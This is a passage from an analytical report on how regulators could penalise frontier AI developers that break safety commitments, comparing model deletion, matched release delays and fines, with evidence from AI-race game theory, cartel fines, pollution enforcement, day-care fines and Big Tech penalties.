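
Before 2021, the FTC let some companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". Deletion can deter companies even when the FTC cannot fine them for a first offence. But it had little deterrent value against Cambridge Analytica, which had already shut down.

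Rite Aid's case is the closest to a broken safety commitment, because the FTC alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test its face recognition system's accuracy before using it. The FTC also barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance, in effect a five-year suspension.

Model deletion orders would be difficult to apply to a frontier developer that skipped a test. Former commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, quoted by Mintz, says the FTC's authority comes from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation". Everalbum could not lawfully have built the same models from the same photos, whereas a developer that skips a test could have trained the same model and released it eight weeks later. Deleting that model would therefore take away much more than the developer gained from the breach.

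Deletion makes more sense if the developer promised not to train the model at all. If it agreed to pause training until it had secured its computers, but secretly trained a new model, the whole model would be a gain from the breach. Deletion would also be reasonable if the missing test, once run, showed that nobody could make the model safe.

The FTC has become less willing to use severe remedies. In July 2023 one of its officials called deletion a "significant part" of its enforcement strategy for AI. But in December 2025 the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote customer reviews. Hogan Lovells notes that the order banned Rytr from offering any such service, though it did not require deletion. Ensor and Feldman (2026) report in *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* that the FTC decided the case had unduly burdened AI innovation.

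In March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) treats this as a sign that the agency might stop ordering such deletions.

### A delay of eight weeks

A matched delay makes the developer wait for the same length of time that it saved by breaking its commitment. Suppose a developer has promised an eight-week outside test, but finishes a model on 1 March and releases it that day instead of on 26 April. A rival that keeps a similar promise releases an equally good model on 12 April. The breach has given the developer a six-week lead over the rival when it should have been two weeks behind.

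A year later, a regulator proves the breach and orders the developer to hold back its next model for eight weeks. Without the order, the developer would again have released its model six weeks before the rival. With the order, it releases two weeks after the rival, as it would have done without the original breach. But the order in which the companies release their models is only part of what the breach changed:

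| Advantage from the breach | What the delay restores | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | The original order of the two companies | The profit from the first eight weeks |
| Users | A chance for the rival to win some back | Customers who have built their software around the model |
| Data | Nothing | Eight weeks of conversations, which may have helped train the next model |
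| Knowledge | Nothing | What engineers learned from watching real users |
| Investment | Little, though the next funding round may be harder | Money raised and computers bought during the lead |

Other remedies can remove some of this advantage. A court can take the profit from the first eight weeks and order the developer to delete the conversations. But the engineers will still know what they learned, so the delay may have to be longer to compensate. If the extra data and knowledge let the developer finish its next model three weeks sooner, an eleven-week delay would restore the original order.

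A delay matched to the time saved needs a multiplier, just as a fine does. With a 25% chance of punishment, a developer that saves eight weeks would expect to lose only two. If every week were worth the same, the delay would have to be 32 weeks to remove the gain. But weeks become more valuable as a company grows. Suppose the eight weeks gained were worth $20 million each in profit, or $160 million in total, and each week's delay to the next model costs $60 million. The delay would have to cost $640 million for the expected cost to equal the gain, so about eleven weeks would be enough. A fixed delay therefore remains a deterrent as the industry grows, unlike a fixed fine.

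American courts already impose similar delays on companies that steal trade secrets. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states have adopted, lets a court keep an injunction in place long enough to eliminate the commercial advantage gained from the theft. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), a federal appeals court upheld a two-year ban on a company that had used a rival's secrets to develop a tape recorder. The ban roughly matched the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop one. Courts have not applied this approach to safety tests, and a regulator would probably need a statute that expressly allowed it.

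The order also has to specify when the delay begins, which should be when the developer gives the finished model to an outside laboratory. If the delay began on the day of the judgment and the next model needed ten more weeks of work, an eight-week ban would not postpone its release. The developer might submit an unfinished model to start the delay early, so it should be allowed to release only the version it submitted, with no changes except safety repairs.

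Even then, the developer can spend the eight weeks training its next model. A stricter order could also stop large training runs, and a regulator might check compliance by monitoring how much computing power the developer uses. Such an order would come closer to restoring the rival's position, but it would also stop research that might have made later models safer.

### Customers, copies and proof

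Suspension, deletion and delay can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the British MP Alistair Carns complained that UK hospitals had been piloting it, CXM (2026) reports. If a model gives users $50 million a week in benefits beyond what they pay for it, an eight-week suspension makes them lose $400 million in benefits that nobody else gains.

A regulator can limit this harm by letting existing customers keep the model while banning new sales. The developer would then hand over its profit from those customers so that it didn't gain from the exception. The regulator could also give hospitals time to move to an older model. But if the model itself is dangerous, for example because it can help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator can't safely wait for customers to switch.

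Deletion can also be far out of proportion to the breach. Under an order that covers any model developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, a developer could lose a $1 billion model because of a few thousand photographs. LaLonde distinguishes destroying a model from removing only the unlawful data and its effects. When removal is impossible, the developer would have to destroy the model to comply with either order.

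LaLonde describes several ways to avoid this, based on a classification by researchers at Amazon Web Services. Retraining the model without the unlawful data is reliable but very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to reduce the data's influence to almost nothing without retraining, but the methods are still new. A developer can also prepare in advance by training separate smaller models on different parts of its data and combining them, so it has to replace only the affected part. None of these methods helps with a skipped test, because there is no unlawful data to remove.

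Anthropic raised a similar objection to the suspension of Fable 5. It argued that one narrow way around a model's safeguards should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable if rivals' models posed the same danger and stayed on sale. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law.

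Deletion is also difficult because a developer can store copies of a model in several data centres and supply them to cloud companies. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy and no order can recall them all. The developer may also have used the model's answers to train a smaller one that keeps some of its abilities. An order that ignored such models would be easy to avoid, but one that covered every model derived in any way from the original could destroy years of lawful work. A court could reasonably limit the order to models that would perform noticeably worse without the original's contribution.

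A developer can prove that it has deleted a particular file, but not that no other copy exists. Inspectors can compare storage records with the copies the developer has declared, and an executive can certify the deletion and face prosecution if the certification is false. Draft EU rules would let the Commission inspect model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Employees who know about a hidden copy may be the best source of evidence. The court should place one sealed copy with an independent custodian before the developer deletes the rest, because an appeal court might need to test the model again.

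These problems make deletion a poor general penalty for broken safety commitments. A delay is easier to match to what the developer gained from the breach. It is also easier to check, because the public can see whether the developer has released a new model.

### A race in which offenders lose speed

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examined a penalty of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used a mathematical model of two developers racing to dominate a market. In each round, a developer chooses to be safe or unsafe. Being safe costs it c and moves it forward one step. Being unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also divide a small benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. With the authors' main values (b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5), a developer earns the following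 in each round:

| Developer's choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The first developer to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, and they share it if they finish together. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If d is the chance of that disaster, the average earnings per round over the whole race, including the prize, are:

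| Developer's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − d) | 77 × (1 − d) |

Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if the risk of disaster is below about a third, because they finish sooner. Above that level, both would be better off if both were safe. But developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and unsafe development still spreads if the risk is below about 78%. (When the prize is very large, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).) A penalty is most useful between these thresholds, where each developer is tempted into a race that leaves both worse off.

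Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other, before the race, to be safe. The promise binds them only if both agree. A developer can refuse and race openly without penalty, but one that promises and then cheats loses speed. A penalty of 0.5 cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 1, the same as a safe rival's, and a penalty of 1 cuts it to 0.5, half the safe rival's speed.

Developers can follow one of five strategies. They can refuse to promise and always be safe, refuse and always be unsafe, promise and cheat, keep their promise but leave punishment to someone else, or keep their promise and punish cheats. In the main version, developers that are willing to promise become unsafe if the rival refuses, so refusing does not give the rival an easy win.

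When the risk is low, most developers race openly and refuse to make safety promises. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common developers are those that keep their promises and punish others for breaking theirs. At higher risks, most developers act safely without any promise. Compared with punishing all unsafe conduct, optional promises generally produce more safety in the middle range and allow more risk-taking when the risk is low. The paper counts the extra risk-taking at low risk as a benefit, because punishing everyone would slow useful innovation.

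Commitments work best when the penalty slows the cheat much more than the developer imposing it. Developers are safer in the middle range if punishing a rival reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1. Some cheats remain if both lose 1.

A company might punish a rival by ending joint research or suing it, but both would take staff away from its own work. Developers that keep their promises but never punish anyone lose no staff time and still benefit when other companies punish violators. Competition law may also forbid rivals to organise penalties among themselves.

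An institution outside the race, such as the EU, can punish a developer that cheats without slowing those that kept their promises. Han and colleagues found broadly similar results when an institution imposed the penalty. Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.5 weakened its effect in the middle range, even though 0.5 exactly cancels the speed gained by cheating. They left out the cost of running the institution and assumed that it always catches cheats, so a real regulator would need a larger penalty.

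### How well the race fits real developers

Han and colleagues count only the developers' own earnings when they conclude that low-risk racing is desirable, so their calculation leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the public. If that harm were ten times what each unsafe developer lost, two safe developers would be better for society whenever the risk was above about 3%, rather than a third. Letting developers refuse to make safety commitments would then be dangerous at most levels of risk, and only a law that applied to everyone could prevent unsafe racing.

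The prize of 10,000 also far exceeds the 200 that two safe developers together earn during the race. Real developers earn large sums from each AI model. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which Han co-wrote, acknowledges that existing models focus too much on races with a single winner and leave out users, who may avoid a developer they don't trust.

Han and colleagues study pairs of developers drawn from a population of 100, in which companies copy strategies that succeed. In reality, there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their managers can plan ahead. The researchers expect the same general results with more companies in each race, but a penalty might work differently if slowing one developer helped another careless one to win. In the main analysis, each developer also knows whether its rival has cheated, but a real developer would seldom know that a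 rival had secretly skipped a test.

People may respond to being slowed down in ways that the 2021 calculations leave out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race in pairs, with the same earnings per round. Unsafe players moved faster but risked losing everything if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose to be unsafe. Players were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead.

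The finding about falling behind is tentative. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. The players were also members of the public in a short online game, not executives. But if developers behave the same way, a company that has just served an eight-week delay will be more tempted to skip its next test. The regulator should therefore watch that test especially closely and impose a longer delay for a second breach.

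## What other industries show about profitable violations

No authority has publicly fined a frontier developer for breaking a safety commitment, so evidence on whether penalties work has to come from other settings. Researchers have studied price-fixing companies, polluting factories and parents who collect their children late. Large technology companies have also paid very large fines. None of these cases closely matches frontier AI, and they help with different parts of the problem.

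### Cartels that profit after paying

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Its members earn extra profit for years and hide the agreement, much as a developer might hide a skipped test.

Several studies have found that fines on cartels are too low. Combe and Monnier, in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), compared fines with illegal gains in 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009. They concluded that the fines were moderate whatever the chance of detection. Only one of the 64 decisions imposed fines large enough to deter by their standard.

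Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, report similar results for 75 cartels punished in the United States. They added up fines, payments to customers who sued, and prison time valued at $6 million a year. They compared this total with the harm to customers divided by a 25% to 30% chance of being caught and convicted. The total came to 9% to 21% of the second figure, and the penalties were too low for 73 of the 75 cartels. Valuing a year in prison at $60 million would hardly have changed the result.

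Connor and Lande left out legal costs and damage to reputation because they could not measure them, though they think both are usually small. The chance of detection is also uncertain, and their earlier review of the research put it at 20% to 24%, according to AAI (2014), an American group that campaigns for stronger competition law. But their figures imply that penalties were roughly 35% to 70% of what the cartels overcharged, so the average cartel would have made money even if it had been certain of getting caught.

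Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, dispute the standard that Combe and Monnier applied. Becker's condition divides the gain from an offence by the chance of punishment. For a cartel that lasts several years, both the gain and the chance of detection can be measured per year or over the cartel's whole life. Combe and Monnier divided the total gain by the yearly chance of detection.

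Suppose a cartel earns an extra €10 million a year for eight years, and the authorities have a 15% chance of discovering it each year. Combe and Monnier's method divides the total gain of €80 million by 0.15, which gives a fine of €533 million. But the chance of discovery at some point in the eight years is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. Dividing the total gain by that chance gives a fine of only €110 million.

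Allain and colleagues calculate an even lower figure because a company can leave a cartel at any time. Each year, the company weighs another €10 million in profit against a 15% chance of paying the fine, so a fine slightly above €67 million makes staying unprofitable.

| Method | Calculation | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the total gain once | 8 × €10 million | €80 million |
| Combe and Monnier | €80 million / 15% | €533 million |
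| Total gain and overall chance | €80 million / 73% | €110 million |
| Allain and colleagues | €10 million / 15% | €67 million |

Allain and colleagues would charge whichever is larger, the €67 million or the full €80 million gain. They tested 121 fines that the Commission imposed on individual companies between 2005 and 2010. Depending on their assumptions about prices and demand, roughly 30% to 80% of the fines were large enough to deter. That share is sensitive to the yearly chance of detection. In one typical scenario, it was 60% if the chance was 20%, but only 33% if the chance was 10%.

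They are right that Combe and Monnier's formula mixes a total with a yearly figure, and so sets the required fine too high for long-lasting cartels. However, their own method favors the Commission. They counted fines before reductions for companies that confessed, so some companies paid less than they assumed. They also assumed that a company that leaves a cartel can no longer be punished for its earlier conduct. The 15% figure may also be too high, since it comes from cartels that the authorities eventually caught.

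The two sides disagree less about whether fines at least recover the gain. Allain and colleagues found that 50% to 80% of fines recovered it, which means that many companies kept part of their profit. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing*, a summary of research by the think tank Bruegel, reports that the fine was smaller than the extra profit for 27 of 63 companies (43%) on cautious estimates of that profit, and for 81% on higher estimates.

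All these studies cover only cartels that the authorities found. Bos, Davies and Ormosi, in *The deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, warn that detected cartels may differ from those that stayed hidden or never formed. The studies compare fines with estimated gains, and do not show whether a larger fine would have changed anyone's behaviour.

The dispute over duration matters for AI because some safety breaches continue and others happen once. A developer that saves $20 million a year by leaving its model weights poorly protected can stop at any time, like a cartel member. If inspectors have a 15% chance of catching it each year, a fine of about $133 million would make it cheaper to fix the problem. A developer that gains $600 million by skipping a test cannot undo the breach by stopping. If investigators have a 15% chance of catching it in each of three years, their overall chance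 is about 39%, and the fine has to be about $1.55 billion to cancel the expected gain.

Delays in punishment would weaken deterrence more for AI developers than they do for cartels. The VoxEU article estimates that a cartel member can expect punishment 10 to 20 years after deciding to break the law, by which time the managers responsible may have retired. In today's money, a fine due in ten years costs a company 61% of its face value if the company earns a 5% annual return, but only 11% if it earns 25%, as a fast-growing AI developer might.

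Any member of a cartel can report the others, and authorities encourage this by cancelling the fine of a company that does. Allain and colleagues calculate that this lowers the fine needed in the example from €67 million to about €57 million. A developer that skips a test on its own has no partners who could report it, although its employees could.

### Paper mills that watched their neighbours

Researchers can observe how companies behave after a pollution penalty because American factories have to report what they release into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, used monthly reports from 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds among mills across the state.

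When one mill was fined, other mills improved almost as much as it did. Shimshack and Ward argue that managers do not know how strict their regulator is and learn from what happens to neighbouring mills. The effect on other mills fell from 64% in the first year after the fine to 27% in the second. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about another 1%. EPA's policy is to recover at least what a violator gained, but few of the violations in this sample led to any fine, so even a modest one may have come as a surprise.

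The mills reported their own pollution, which is a weakness in the data. However, Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and employees who file false reports risk prison. Regulators also choose when to fine, so something else, such as public anger about pollution, could have led to both the fine and the improvement. The researchers allowed for many such differences between states and years but could not rule out all of them.

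California's attorney general could probably produce a similar effect by winning a first case under SB 53, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them would study the judgment. But they would also see how small the fine was. A small fine can deter a paper mill without deterring an AI developer, because a mill saves far less by delaying maintenance than a developer gains by releasing a model six weeks early. The mills' violations also appeared in their monthly reports. If AI developers can easily hide a breach, they may respond to a competitor's fine by hiding their own breaches better.

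A fine can also make other companies behave worse. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) examines several hundred large American manufacturers. When a regulator punished one factory, other factories under the same regulator polluted less, even in different industries. But factories in the same industry and area that answered to a different regulator polluted more. The likely reason is that the punished factory and others under its regulator produce less, so rivals under other regulators gain customers and pollute more as they expand.

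Evans and colleagues estimate that this increase could cancel up to 70% of the improvement at the other factories under the original regulator. They call the figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on how easily customers can switch. Businesses can often switch between AI models quickly, and each developer has only a few rivals, so the effect could be large. If California held back one developer's model, customers might move to a rival that had tested its model less thoroughly. A law that covers every company selling in a market, as the EU's does, reduces this problem within that market. The shift can also help, as in the Texas bonding study, where production moved to companies with better records.

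### Penalties that grow with each violation

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA treats the worst repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this adds to deterrence. The study's sample was 107,705 factories, according to a summary by Figueiredo.

Blundell and colleagues built a model of when factories invest in cleaner equipment, fitted it to the factories' actual records, and used it to simulate a system without escalation. If total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep the damage at its current level, total fines would have to rise by 519%.

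Escalation makes better use of the same money because a factory with one violation has a strong reason to avoid the next. The regulator can treat a first mistake leniently and keep its most severe penalties as a threat. However, nobody has abolished escalation and measured the result. These percentages come from a simulation and are only as reliable as its assumptions about how managers plan.

New York's RAISE Act sets a higher maximum fine for later violations, but escalation works only if regulators catch the same company more than once. If a developer skips the tests for four models and has a 25% chance of getting caught each time, regulators have only about a 26% chance of catching it at least twice. By the second time, it may have moved on to a much more powerful model. Air pollution usually does its damage gradually, which gives regulators time to raise penalties. But a single release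 of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon could cause a disaster, so the penalty for a first serious breach cannot be light.

Closer scrutiny is easier to carry over from other industries to AI than rising fines are. After a first proven breach, a regulator could inspect every later release by that developer, which would raise the chance of detecting further breaches.

### Late parents at the day-care centre

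A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks. Some parents collected their children late, forcing a teacher to stay after closing time. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness at the six centres rose to nearly twice its earlier level and stayed there after they dropped the fine.

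One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this explanation intuitively powerful. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents, who had not known what would happen if they were often late, may also have learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels.

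Either explanation could apply to an AI developer. Staff at some developers keep safety commitments partly because they believe in them, and a $1 million fine could turn an argument about public safety into one about a small budget item. If the maximum fine is published, managers also know the worst penalty they could face. The result after the fine ended is also worrying, because it suggests that legislators who start with a low penalty may not be able to restore the earlier attitude by repealing it.

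But ten day-care centres are limited evidence for this conclusion. The study tested only one small fine, so it does not show how parents would respond to a large one. It also recorded only a weekly average for each centre, a limitation that Gneezy and Rustichini set out to correct in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). And parents have a personal relationship with the teacher, whereas a developer's managers answer to investors and may never meet the people an untested model could harm.

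The design of a fine also seems to matter. When a French city began to fine late parents, lateness fell instead of rising. The city had first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a family as a last resort. Parents had reason to see the fine as a punishment and could not pay to be late as often as they liked. A developer that risks suspension as well as a fine is in a similar position.

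### Fines alone and fines with inspections

The studies above each look at one kind of offender. *What Works?*, a systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016), combined the results of dozens of studies on deterring corporate crime. It covered laws, punishments, and non-punitive measures such as inspections and advice, both separately and in combination. Single measures generally had weak or inconsistent effects, but combinations reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

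The studies in the review measured offences ranging from pollution to unsafe workplaces, and many could not separate the effect of enforcement from whatever prompted it. For instance, regulators inspect companies they already suspect, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. An average across such studies is therefore a rough guide. It does not prove that large fines fail, because many of the punishments studied were small.

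Combined measures probably have the same advantage with AI developers, because no one can fine a developer for a hidden breach until an inspector or an employee finds it. The review is much less useful for deciding how large the fine should be, since hardly any of the companies studied had as much to gain from one violation as a frontier developer does.

### What Facebook and Google did after their fines

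Large technology companies are the closest match to frontier developers in wealth and speed of growth, and some of them are frontier developers. In 2012 Facebook settled with the FTC by agreeing to an order not to mislead users about their privacy. In 2019 the FTC accused it of breaking that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time.

The payment equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit that year. Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers reported the sum. Facebook had already told investors to expect a bill of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise doesn't show that they thought the fine was trivial, but it does suggest that the fine did not threaten the business. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they doubted that it would deter Facebook.

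The settlement also required a new privacy programme, an independent assessor and regular certification by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had not fully complied and said the assessor had found gaps in the programme. Meta denied breaking the order and accused the agency of a political stunt. Some of the conduct the FTC described predated the 2019 settlement, so it is weak evidence that the fine failed. The assessor's report is more informative, because without an assessor the FTC might never have learned about the gaps.

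In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. It gave Google 90 days to stop or pay up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover for each further day. Google changed its results page before the deadline to let rival services bid for space, but rivals complained that this did not help them much. In March 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view, under a newer law, that Google's search results still favoured its own services.

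The Commission then fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over the Android operating system and €1.49 billion in 2019 over search advertising, although a court annulled the 2019 fine. In September 2025 it fined Google another €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, a sum equal to less than two weeks of 2024 profit for Google's parent company. The Commission said the conduct it was punishing had begun by 2014 and was still going on, which means it had continued through all three earlier fines. Google disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal.

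Google changed its shopping results when it faced a deadline and a daily charge for missing it, but large fines for past conduct did not lead it to change its profitable advertising business. Those fines concerned other products, so its managers may have believed that the advertising business was lawful. Evidence from two companies cannot establish how fines affect technology companies in general, and nobody knows what either company would have done without the fines.

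A frontier developer might likewise correct the specific breach that a regulator names while taking similar risks with its next model. Regulators would also have less time to act. The shopping investigation took almost seven years, but the Commission could still order Google to change the service because it was still operating. A developer would probably have withdrawn an untested model long before then.
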